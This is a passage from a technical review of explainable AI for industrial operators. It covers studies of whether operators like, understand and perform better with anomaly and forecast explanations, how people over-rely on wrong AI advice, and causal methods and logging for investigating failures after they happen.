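An operator can read an up-to-date explanation in time and still learn nothing from it, or learn something false. Researchers have asked operators whether explanations are helpful, tested whether operators understand them, measured how well people do a task with them, and recorded whether people follow the AI when it is wrong. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Much of the evidence on task performance and reliance on the AI comes from factory inspection, medicine and simulated spacecraft rather than control rooms.

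### Whether operators like explanations

At the Boxberg power station in Germany, a team of four or five operators watches a 900-megawatt unit around the clock. They would call a shift good if little happened, but an anomaly can mean searching through hundreds of signals on several screens. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, describe a dashboard meant to shorten that search. An autoencoder detects anomalies in the unit's data, and the dashboard explains each one in five ways:

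- similar past anomalies;
- a ring-shaped chart of how much each signal contributed;
- the actual trend of a signal beside the trend the autoencoder expected;
- the alarms that occurred at the same time;
- a short text that summarises the rest.

In September 2023, Dix and colleagues presented the dashboard to operators on a training day and then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The operators rated each part from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). Nobody rated the text, because the researchers added it after a suggestion from the interviews.

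The chart of signal contributions got the highest ratings because it would help the control room decide where to send a field operator. The operators also liked the comparison with the expected trend, since their current screens do not show a signal's limits beside its readings. They said the alarm list would save them from searching for the relevant alarms, though the researchers had doubted its value because the control system already displays every alarm.

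These interviews are good evidence of what operators want, but not of whether the dashboard helps, because nobody used it to diagnose a fault and the researchers recorded no times or errors. Operators who have just seen a demonstration may also hold back criticism from the people who built the dashboard.

The favourite chart needs particular caution because it shows each signal's reconstruction error, a form of error ranking. In the tests by Fung and colleagues, error ranking often put the wrong signal first. It may work better at Boxberg, but the study there did not check it against known faults. If the tank's level sensor L were faulty, a chart that led a field operator to check the flow meter F would look just as helpful in an interview as one that named L.

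In another study, Fung and colleagues surveyed seven practitioners, most of them in security or engineering roles, and showed them a sample list of signals from an attack on the SWaT water plant. They told the participants how long such a list might be and how often it would leave out the manipulated component (the miss rate). The participants then rated the usefulness of each combination of length and miss rate from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings, with the miss rates in brackets.

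| Signals shown | High miss rate | Medium miss rate | Low miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

The high miss rates are roughly the same as those of error ranking on SWaT with one of the detectors. Practitioners who knew those rates rated the lists 2.14 at most, while the Boxberg operators preferred an error-ranking chart to the rest of their dashboard. The comparison is rough because the two groups had different jobs and rated different displays, but it suggests that a plant should tell operators the miss rate before asking for their opinion.

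Longer lists scored higher mainly because they omitted the responsible signal less often. When both omitted it 10% of the time, a list of 5 signals scored 4.14 and a list of 20 scored 3.14. A list of all 34 signals, which can never omit it, scored only 2.43. Each extra signal is another instrument someone may have to check, and some participants already complained of "wild goose chases" after false alarms.

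Fung and colleagues conclude that practitioners prefer 10 to 20 signals. That range is reasonable given the accuracy of current rankings, but a more accurate ranking could be shorter. With only seven participants, one person changing an answer by one point would move the average by 0.14, the entire difference between 4.29 and 4.43.

### Whether operators understand explanations

The Boxberg study was part of EXPLAIN, a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025. Other researchers in the project found more problems when they tested explanations in copper mining and paper making. For *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) worked with 14 control-room operators, eight from a mining company and six from a pulp mill.

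At the mine, a neural network predicted the copper concentration in flotation, which separates copper minerals from crushed ore. At the mill, another predicted Kappa, a measure of how much lignin (the substance that binds wood fibres) remains in the pulp. A dashboard showed the forecast, its past accuracy, the sensors' trends and an attribution for each sensor, labelled "feature importance".

Most operators did not understand the importance scores at first glance. The scores still had some value, because they prompted operators to look at the high-scoring sensors first. But operators who knew little about AI took an important sensor to be a cause, and some could not see why Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. It was important because the latest value of a slow process is often the best predictor of the next one. In the tank, likewise, the present level is the best predictor of the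 level a minute from now, although the open valve V makes the level rise.

Some operators also misread bands that showed the accuracy of past forecasts. They thought the bands were limits within which they should keep the process.

The most dangerous misunderstanding was that the software could make changes itself. Most participants believed that the model adjusted the important inputs to improve the results, and a few thought it could act on the process directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operators were thinking of the automatic control functions they already used. At the tank, an operator with this belief might leave V open and wait for the anomaly detector to close it.

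Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, report a stricter test with the same operators. They covered the forecast with a piece of paper and asked each operator to predict it from the explanations. Only two of seven operators in pulp making and two of six in flotation used the explanations. The others used the sensors they normally rely on to predict what the process would do. The totals of seven and six do not match the numbers recruited at each site, and the paper does not explain the difference.

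An operator can answer correctly in this test without understanding the model. If V is open and the tank is filling, an operator who knows the tank will predict a rising level without any explanation, and a good model will forecast the same. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend a balance of correct and incorrect forecasts. When the model is wrong, an operator who predicts from knowledge of the process will give a different answer from one who has worked out what the model computed.

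### Why Boxberg's operators were more positive

Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone was not enough, yet the operators at Boxberg gave a similar display their highest ratings. One possible reason is that the operators had different tasks. After an anomaly alarm, an operator needs to know where to look, and a list of signals is enough for that. Operators who receive a forecast need to know what to change, which depends on causes. Operators in the pulp mill also can't quickly detect a wrong adjustment, because its effects typically take hours to appear.

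The scores also measured different things. At Boxberg, a high score meant that a signal had departed from its expected trend, and the operator could select the signal to see the gap. In the forecasting study, a high score meant that the model relied on a sensor, which might be reading normally. The flotation operators' display omitted some sensors they normally used and included inputs they never used, such as the day of the month.

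How the researchers asked their questions may matter most. At Boxberg, they presented the dashboard to the operators before asking for ratings. In the mine and the mill, operators had to say what they saw before anyone explained it, and Brorsson and colleagues point out that explaining first could have hidden some misunderstandings. The Boxberg operators may have had similar misunderstandings that a 15-minute interview about helpfulness did not reveal. None of the studies varied these factors separately, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

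Later in the project, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) compared counterfactuals and feature importance in a study with five operators in the pulp and paper industry, who preferred to have both (*Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*). But the five operators whom Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed in the control room of a paper mill did not want to spend much time interacting with an AI system (*eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*). A display that keeps the details one click away, as suggested for alarm floods, can offer both types of explanation without taking much of the operators' time.

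*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook by the EXPLAIN Project based on its results, adds that operators often do not distinguish the model from its explanation. They could therefore distrust a good detector because of a poor explanation, or trust a bad one because its explanation is convincing.

### Whether people perform better

Some experiments have measured people's performance as well as their opinions. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the AXIS dissertation described earlier, tested 30 people who diagnosed anomalies with the help of an AI agent. They were divided into three groups, which worked with an agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person completed one session in which the agent explained its recommendations and one in which it did not.

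The researchers counted correct diagnoses and timed them. They used questionnaires to measure trust, confidence, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on). People performed better and reported more trust, confidence and situation awareness in the sessions with explanations. The agent's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on their trust.

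Trust is useful only if it depends on how good the agent is. Suppose one agent is right in nine out of ten diagnoses and another in six out of ten. People who trust both enough to always follow their advice will make four times as many mistakes with the worse agent. If a plant adds explanations to a poor agent, its operators could trust the agent more without having a good reason to.

The result does not prove that people ignored the agent's accuracy. Each person used an agent with only one level of accuracy and had no other to compare it with. With only about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. It was better at detecting the effect of explanations, because everyone worked both with and without them.

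The evidence from factory inspection is stronger. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with every available worker on one shift at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker inspected 200 product images, for a total of 9,600 assessments, which implies 48 workers. All saw an image of a faultless product and a quality score from an AI system. Some also saw a heat map that marked the suspected defect.

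Workers with the heat map found 93% of the defects, while those with only the score found 82%. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on faulty and faultless products) was 96.3%, compared with 88.6%. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

The AI system alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score would have done better by accepting every prediction, while workers with the heat map did slightly better than the system alone. Much of the heat map's benefit may have come from workers no longer rejecting correct predictions.

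These conditions were unusually good for an explanation, because the worker could settle the question within seconds by comparing the marked spot with the faultless product. An operator who reads "check L", by contrast, may have to send someone to the tank.

Across many kinds of task, the average benefit is much smaller. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People did better with AI advice and explanations than with no help, but explanations added only a little to the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation (attribution, counterfactual or example) made no significant difference, so a plant is unlikely to solve the problem just by switching types.

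### What people do when the AI is wrong

Over-reliance shows up only in the cases where the AI is wrong, and an average over all cases can hide it. Senoner and colleagues scored these cases separately in the factory and in a second experiment, in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays:

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heat map |
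|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, heat maps helped people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. Radiologists with heat maps followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right.

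How often the AI is right therefore determines whether an explanation with this effect does any good. For the radiologists, the heat map added 9.7 percentage points when the AI was right and cost 6.9 points when it was wrong. If those figures stayed the same, the overall change would be

gain = 9.7 × share of correct predictions − 6.9 × share of wrong predictions

The gain from the heat map is about 6.4 points when the AI is right 80% of the time. It falls to zero when the AI's accuracy is about 42%, and below that the gain becomes a loss.

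Few hospitals would use a system that poor, but in tests by Fung and colleagues, even with the best detector, error ranking put the right signal first in only 39% of detected manipulations. The comparison is rough because an X-ray question has two possible answers, whereas an operator who rejects the wrong signal still has to find the right one. People would probably also become more sceptical of advice that failed so often. Still, an explanation that mainly makes people agree with the software is much riskier in a plant with inaccurate rankings than it was for the radiologists.

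Other medical experiments show that training does not remove the problem. University of Michigan researchers and their colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians X-ray cases of patients with respiratory failure, along with an AI rating. Half of the clinicians also received heat maps. According to Healthcare Dive, systematically biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and the heat maps did not reduce the harm. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that a model could be biased in this way. A heat map may show that a model is relying on the wrong part of an image, but this helps only viewers who recognise the warning.

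In *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, Prinster and Mahmood (2024) report an experiment in which 220 physicians received both correct and incorrect advice about chest X-rays. Some saw a local explanation, which marks the important part of the image, and others saw a global one, which shows similar images from earlier cases. DOTmed's *Incorrect AI advice influences diagnostic decisions* (2024) gives the results. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones, so neither type gave much protection. Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when they saw a local explanation, which leaves less opportunity to notice a mistake.

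Fluent written explanations may be especially persuasive to people who cannot check them. In an experiment on diagnosing skin conditions, Digital Health Insights reports, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% when they received only a wrong answer and by 21.1% when a language model also explained it. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the benefits in this research depended on users' expertise. Control-room operators are experts on their process, which should help them spot an implausible diagnosis. But they may know little about AI, as the misunderstandings in the mine and the mill showed.

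Checking is harder when time is short. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which people diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults under time pressure. An AI agent called Daphne gave either a basic explanation, which described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, or an advanced one, which gave numerical likelihoods and detailed reasons. People performed worse when the diagnosis was highly uncertain, and the advanced explanations helped most in those cases.

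This is evidence against making every urgent message as short as possible. But the advanced version added both numbers and reasons, so we cannot tell which helped. The experiment also compared levels of uncertainty and detail rather than different deadlines, so it does not show how much detail an operator could use with two minutes left instead of ten.

### Narrowing the search or persuading

People could perform better with explanations for two reasons. An explanation may show them where to look, after which they check the evidence themselves. Or it may persuade them by making the advice look well founded, whether or not it is correct.

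Both accounts predict better results when the AI is right, so a study with mostly correct advice cannot distinguish them. When the AI is wrong, people who check the evidence should discover the error, while people who have been persuaded should follow the bad advice. The factory workers' results fit the first account, and the radiologists' results fit the second.

A likely reason is that a missing component is easy to see once a heat map marks the spot, while a faint shadow on a lung is still ambiguous. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the factory's AI being more accurate and its workers having an image of a faultless product beside each one they inspected.

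If ease of checking is the reason, the wording of a plant's message matters a great deal. An operator cannot check "L accounts for 40% of the alarm", but can check "V has been open for four minutes and L has not moved" in seconds by looking at two trends. If L has in fact been rising, the operator can see that the software is wrong.

The operators at Boxberg agreed that AI should only raise alarms and leave the decision to them. This protects them from an AI system that acts wrongly by itself, but they can still be persuaded by a wrong suggestion, and an operator who accepts every suggestion is not really making the decision.

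### A test with real operators

Testing a plant's explanations on a simulator can show which account fits them. The Boxberg operators already train on one, and the interviews took place there. Using a simulator also avoids the safety problem that kept researchers out of the control rooms at the mine and the mill.

For the tank, the test needs at least three versions of the alarm:

- the alarm alone;
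- the alarm with the fixed instruction "Close V, then check the level at the tank";
- the alarm with the same instruction and an explanation.

Without the middle version, an improvement might come entirely from the instruction. Each operator should work with all three versions, using different faults and in varying order, so that practice does not favour one version.

The cases should include wrong explanations, false alarms and a fault that the detector misses:

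| What has happened | What the explanation names | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| L is stuck while V is open | L | Whether a correct explanation saves time |
| L is stuck while V is open | F | Whether the operator notices a wrong explanation |
| F reads too high | F | Whether the operator diagnoses other faults as well |
| Both instruments work correctly | L | Whether the operator recognises a false alarm |
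| L is stuck just below 1.2 metres | Nothing, because there is no alarm yet | Whether the operator still watches the tank |

As at work, operators should know that some explanations will be wrong, but not which ones. The simulated tank should keep filling while they read, and other alarms should arrive at a realistic rate. An operator who does well with unlimited time and a single alarm may not do well during a busy shift.

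The software should record when the operator closes V, whether the tank overflows, which instrument the operator checks first, and any harmful action, such as throttling the outlet pipe. Operators can rate their trust afterwards, and the researchers can compare those ratings with how often the explanations were right. The researchers should also ask operators what they expect the software to do next. An operator who expects it to close V has misunderstood the system, even if they found it helpful.

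The report should give separate results for correct and incorrect explanations. The plant can then weight them by how often its own explanations are correct, as in the calculation for the radiologists. If the test contains only correct explanations, this weighting is impossible and the result will be too optimistic. The researchers should also register the main measures before the test, as Senoner and colleagues did, so that they cannot pick the most flattering ones later.

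The hardest requirement is finding enough operators. Suppose people close V in time in 60% of cases without an explanation and in 80% with one. If each person did only one drill, two separate groups would need about 80 people each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Testing each operator on several cases reduces that number, though several results from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. The factory could collect 200 assessments from each worker because each took five seconds, but a drill with the tank takes several minutes, so plants with similar equipment may have to combine their results.

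A small test can still find faults in the design. A test with five operators cannot establish an average improvement, but if two of them throttle the outlet pipe after reading the message, that is good reason to rewrite the message. The plant should also repeat the test after some months of use, because by then operators may have learned which explanations to doubt or stopped checking them.

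## Explaining a failure after it has happened

An operator in a drill has to read an explanation while the simulated tank keeps filling, but an investigator who arrives after a real overflow can let a calculation run for days. The record also covers the minutes after the alarm, so the investigator can recompute an attribution at a more informative point in the event. With a good simulator, the investigator can rerun the event with one thing changed.

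The question is different too. Attributions and counterfactuals for the detector explain its alarm, but the investigator needs to know why the tank overflowed.

### What counts as a cause

A common legal test asks whether the failure would have happened but for the event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, builds on this test. He simplifies a definition that he and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, first published in 2001. It covers "actual causation", which concerns the cause of one particular event, and not general statements such as "level sensors often stick". In plain words, an event is a cause of a failure if:

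- the event and the failure both happened;
- changing the event, perhaps with some other facts held as they were, removes the failure;
- no smaller part of the event would do.

Formally, let *M* be a model of the plant, *u* the background conditions, *X* = *x* the candidate cause (one variable or several) and φ the failure. Then *X* = *x* is an actual cause of φ if:

1. (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *X* = *x* and (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ;
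2. for some other value *x*′ and some set of variables *W* with actual values *w*, (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ;
3. no smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

The sign ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in the model, and ¬ means "not". The square brackets contain the changes, and the model's equations determine everything else. If *W* is empty, the second condition is the legal test.

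Suppose the tank overflowed after L stuck at 0.9 metres and nobody intervened. The investigator can change one component at a time:

| Change in the rerun | Result | Cause of the overflow? |
|---|---|---|
| L reads correctly | V shuts after three minutes, at 1.2 metres | Yes |
| F reads 9.5 throughout | The tank overflows after fourteen minutes | No |
| V shuts at 1.2 metres although L reads 0.9 | The level stops rising | Yes |

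F is not a cause, even with other facts held fixed, because the controller doesn't use it. Yet the first detector's attribution assigned three quarters of the alarm to F.

V counts as a cause even though it correctly followed its command. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had already argued that equations alone cannot settle every case, and added a theory of what is normal. In a later form of this idea, the investigator disregards any rerun that is less normal than what happened. A rerun in which the sensor L works is more normal than the real event, so L still counts as a cause. A rerun in which L sticks and V also disobeys its command has two malfunctions instead of one, so it is disregarded and V no longer counts as a cause. An engineer looking for a remedy should still consider V, because a separate shut-off on the inlet would work whether or not L is right.

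The "other facts" matter when a second cause would have produced the same failure. Suppose the attacker had also planted a program that keeps V open whenever the controller tries to shut it. If L had been correct, the controller would have tried to shut V, the program would have kept it open, and the tank would still have overflowed. L therefore fails the legal test. But the program never acted in the real event. If the investigator holds that fact fixed, a correct L prevents the overflow, so the false reading is a cause and the program is not. In Halpern's own example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock would have.

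The third condition matters if the controller shuts V only when the readings from two level sensors, L and M, both reach 1.2 metres. If both sensors stick at 0.9, correcting one would not make the controller shut V. The cause is then the two stuck sensors together, and each is only part of it.

The definition does not allow circular models, and a feedback loop is circular. The investigator can remove the circularity by treating each minute's value as a separate variable, so that V at one minute affects the level at the next. This also identifies the causes more precisely. One correct reading at minute five would have shut V permanently, because L would then have returned to 0.9 without falling to 0.8. Each false reading after the third minute is therefore a cause by itself, but the earlier ones are not.

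What counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes. If the height of the tank is a variable, it is also a cause, because a tank four metres high would not have overflowed. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to prove a definition of causation right. Researchers can test a definition only on examples where people already have an intuition. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026), which deals with systems that mix discrete actions and continuous change, has the same difficulty.

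### Which obstacles caused the crash

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to a simulated car that a neural network steers past obstacles on a track. The method removes obstacles and runs the simulation again, without examining the inside of the network.

It looks for a "sufficient explanation", a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, with none to spare. Halpern's test instead asks which changes would have prevented the failure. The paper adds three rules, because a car meets its surroundings gradually whereas an image classifier receives its whole input at once:

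- Conditions that affect the whole run, such as the shape of the track, stay fixed.
- Only obstacles that the car's sensor observed can be part of an explanation. An obstacle that the car never reached did not make it crash.
- The rerun must produce the same type of failure. In one example, the car still crashed after the researchers removed an obstacle, but in a different way, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash.

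The engineer has to define "the same type". For the car, it means hitting the same obstacle.

The record might show three unusual events at the tank: a frozen level reading, a restarted pump and a reset flow meter. The software would replay all eight combinations of these events and find that the frozen reading alone floods the tank.

The first algorithm in the paper tries every combination of observed obstacles and returns the smallest one that reproduces the crash. Each extra obstacle doubles the number of runs, so ten obstacles need 1,024 runs.

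The second algorithm removes obstacles at random and records which removals prevent the original crash. It uses these runs to estimate each obstacle's responsibility, which is 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest set of removals that includes the obstacle and prevents the crash. The algorithm then adds obstacles to an empty track, most responsible first, until the crash recurs. It can stop there or search the added obstacles for a smaller explanation.

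Elimelech and colleagues compared the algorithms on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians, with 200 random runs for the second algorithm:

| Obstacles on the track | Every combination | Ranking only | Ranking, then a search for a smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 obstacles, 64 runs | 5 obstacles, 205 runs | 2 obstacles, 237 runs |
| 9 | 2.5 obstacles, 192 runs | 6 obstacles, 206 runs | 2.5 obstacles, 342 runs |
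| 12 | 3 obstacles, 1,024 runs | 7 obstacles, 207 runs | 3 obstacles, 335 runs |
| 15 | 3 obstacles, 1,152 runs | 7.5 obstacles, 207 runs | 3 obstacles, 399 runs |

Ranking alone is quick on crowded tracks, but its explanations include at least half of the obstacles. Adding the extra search finds the smallest explanations. The paper reports that ranking with this search also needs fewer runs than trying every combination, but its figures support this only for 12 and 15 obstacles. With 100 random runs instead of 200, it needed more runs than trying every combination at 15 obstacles too (1,261 against 1,152).

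All 32 crashes involved one controller and one track shape. Elimelech and colleagues say that necessary explanations (the smallest sets whose removal prevents the crash) may suit failure analysis better. They leave these for later work.

### How much would have to change

In that study, an obstacle was either present or absent. A follow-up study, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, lets obstacles move instead. The new measure is

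responsibility = 1 / (1 + *d*)

where *d* is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and removes the original crash.

In one example, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 together explain a crash, but the binary version gives five obstacles a responsibility of 1 because removing any one of them prevents the crash. With distances, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 score 0.55, 0.90 and 0.66, while the other two score 0.36 and 0.38, so the search starts with the right three. Obstacle 8 scores highest because changing it by about 0.11 on the paper's scale is enough to prevent the crash, compared with about 1.8 for the lowest-scoring obstacle.

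Yaacov and colleagues tested the measure on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, with 15 types of track and 10 to 14 obstacles. Their ranking led to an explanation in fewer runs than the binary ranking, often far fewer. Many crashes have several possible explanations, and the new ranking also covered these earlier in 74 of 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, and tied in the other.

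Plant engineers should use the measure carefully, because a change qualifies if it removes the original failure, even if it causes another. If L had stuck at 1.2 metres instead of 0.9, V would have shut and stayed shut, because L would never have fallen to 0.8. This 0.3-metre change would have prevented the overflow but emptied the tank.

The engineer must also choose how to measure distance, and the ranking depends on that choice. Obstacle positions share a unit, but in a plant the engineer would have to compare 0.3 metres of level with a flow in litres a minute.

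### Debugging against a written requirement

Engineers who have a formal requirement can search for a change that makes a failing run pass. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on signals over time, such as "whenever the level reaches 1.2 metres, V shuts within a minute". Software can then label each simulated run as a pass or a fail.

*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a tool that looks for small changes to a system's inputs that would have prevented a failure. In one example, a car's engine exceeded its limit of 4,750 turns a minute. DeCaF changed two of the seven throttle values and one of the three brake values, which kept the engine below the limit. It also derived a rule that limits the throttle and the brake at particular times.

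DeCaF uses a learned approximation of the system to find changes that might make a failing test pass, then tests them in the simulator. On 402 failing tests of three vehicle models, the best version, which looks up the nearest passing runs among those already recorded, found a working change in 82% of cases, averaged over the models. The simulator check is essential because more than half of the changes suggested by the weakest version failed it.

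A change that prevents a failure may still leave the fault in place. At the tank, such a tool might correctly report that an inflow of 14 litres a minute would have prevented the overflow. The level would have stopped rising at 1.96 metres, but L would still have been stuck.

*Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models* (Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues, 2019) describes CPSDebug, an older tool that examines the signals inside the model. CPSDebug learns conditions that hold throughout the passing runs, then lists those that broke in the failing run, in the order they broke. In a simulated aircraft control system with 426 signals, two position sensors failed, one at 2 seconds and the other at 4. The system could tolerate either failure alone. CPSDebug reduced the search to fewer than 20 signals in two groups, one for each moment of failure.

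The tool located three of four test faults. It missed the other, which changed only the timing, because the learned conditions did not cover timing. Two of the three engineers who reviewed the output could not clearly tell cause from effect. The first condition to break is a good place to start looking, but it may not be the cause of the failure.

### Diagrams of how a hazard can arise

A plant without a suitable simulator may still have fault trees. A fault tree starts from a hazard, such as an overflow, and branches into the combinations of failures that could produce it. An attack graph shows how an intruder could move from one weakness to the next, and a resiliency graph combines a fault tree with an attack graph.

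Such a graph can be too large to read, and staff may not have permission to see all of it. *AWARE-RG* (Bashir, Podder and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to what each reader's role requires. A network analyst sees the details of the network and a summary of the process, such as "process control impaired", while process staff see the details of the process and a summary of the network.

This method was tested on a model of a gas plant's flare system, which burns off gas. An analyst proposes an attack path, for example from a hacked server through a controller to the flame going out. If steps are missing, planning software adds them and identifies the conditions the analyst overlooked. If the path is blocked, the software reports the first unmet condition. In one case, an analyst expected a hacked controller to drive a series of valve faults, but the attack would have left the controller unavailable.

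Across 100 queries, explanations showed an average of 6.1 of the model's 90 facts, and the software chose the right level of detail in 96% of cases. A language model translates each question into steps of the graph and can choose the wrong step, so an expert has to check the translation. Studies with practitioners have not yet been done.

A resiliency graph shows the paths an event could have taken but not which one it took, so an investigator can compare those paths with the logs. The investigator needs the full graph, because a view limited to one role may leave out the cause.

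### When a rerun is good evidence

The simulator has to match the plant closely enough, and the first check is to replay the event without changes. If the simulated tank overflows after fourteen minutes but the real one overflowed after eight, the simulator is missing something, perhaps a blockage that halved the outflow. Correcting L in this simulator would still prevent the overflow, but the investigator would not learn about the blockage, which gave the operator six fewer minutes to act.

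An investigator needs complete and trustworthy logs. The log of L shows 0.9 metres throughout, because it contains what the sensor reported. The outflow of 11.5 litres a minute implies that the real level was 1.32 metres, but the investigator can rely on this only if F was correct and nobody altered its record.

The explanation also depends on accurate timing. F leaves its normal range about three minutes after L sticks. If the flow meter's clock is three minutes slow, both events will have the same timestamp in the log, and F may look like the source of the failure.

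Randomness is a further problem. Elimelech and colleagues assume that the same obstacles always produce the same run. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes that the original definition of actual causality covers only systems without randomness, and uses a probabilistic version instead. If the plant is noisy, the investigator should repeat each rerun many times and compare how often the failure occurs.

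A simulator of the tank cannot show what the operator would have done after a different alarm message. Suppose the message named F as the cause and the operator throttled the outlet. If the operator would have closed V after a message that named L, then the wrong message was also a cause of the overflow. Interviews and drills can suggest whether the operator would have done so, but they cannot prove it.

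### What to record

These methods need records that someone must plan for in advance, because most of the information is impossible to recover later.

| Record | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Readings, commands and actual valve positions, with the time at each source | To establish the order of events and set up a rerun |
| The controller's program and settings, including manual changes | To rerun the logic that was in force |
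| What a vehicle or robot observed | To exclude objects that it never detected |
| The detector's input window, after rescaling and the filling of gaps | To repeat the detector's calculation exactly |
| The model version, threshold and anomaly scores, including scores too low for an alarm | To find out why an alarm came late or not at all |
| The explanation method, normal reference and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) | To reproduce an explanation that relies on sampling |
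| For a written explanation, the language model's version, instructions and retrieved documents | To trace a false sentence to the step that produced it |
| The explanation as the operator saw it, and when it appeared and disappeared | To understand what the operator did next |
| Other alarms on the screen and every operator action | To judge what the operator could have noticed |

An explanation recomputed the next day cannot replace the one the operator saw on the screen. It may come from a different version of the model or a different input window, and it may name a different variable.

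Storage is rarely an obstacle to keeping ordinary process data. At 8 bytes a reading, 51 signals recorded once a second take up about 35 megabytes a day. Camera images and raw vibration data need far more space, so a plant may keep only those recorded around the time of each alarm. It will then have none for failures that the detector missed.

The plant should keep one copy of the logs where an intruder in its network cannot change it. It also has to keep the old model files, because a version number is useless without the model it identifies.
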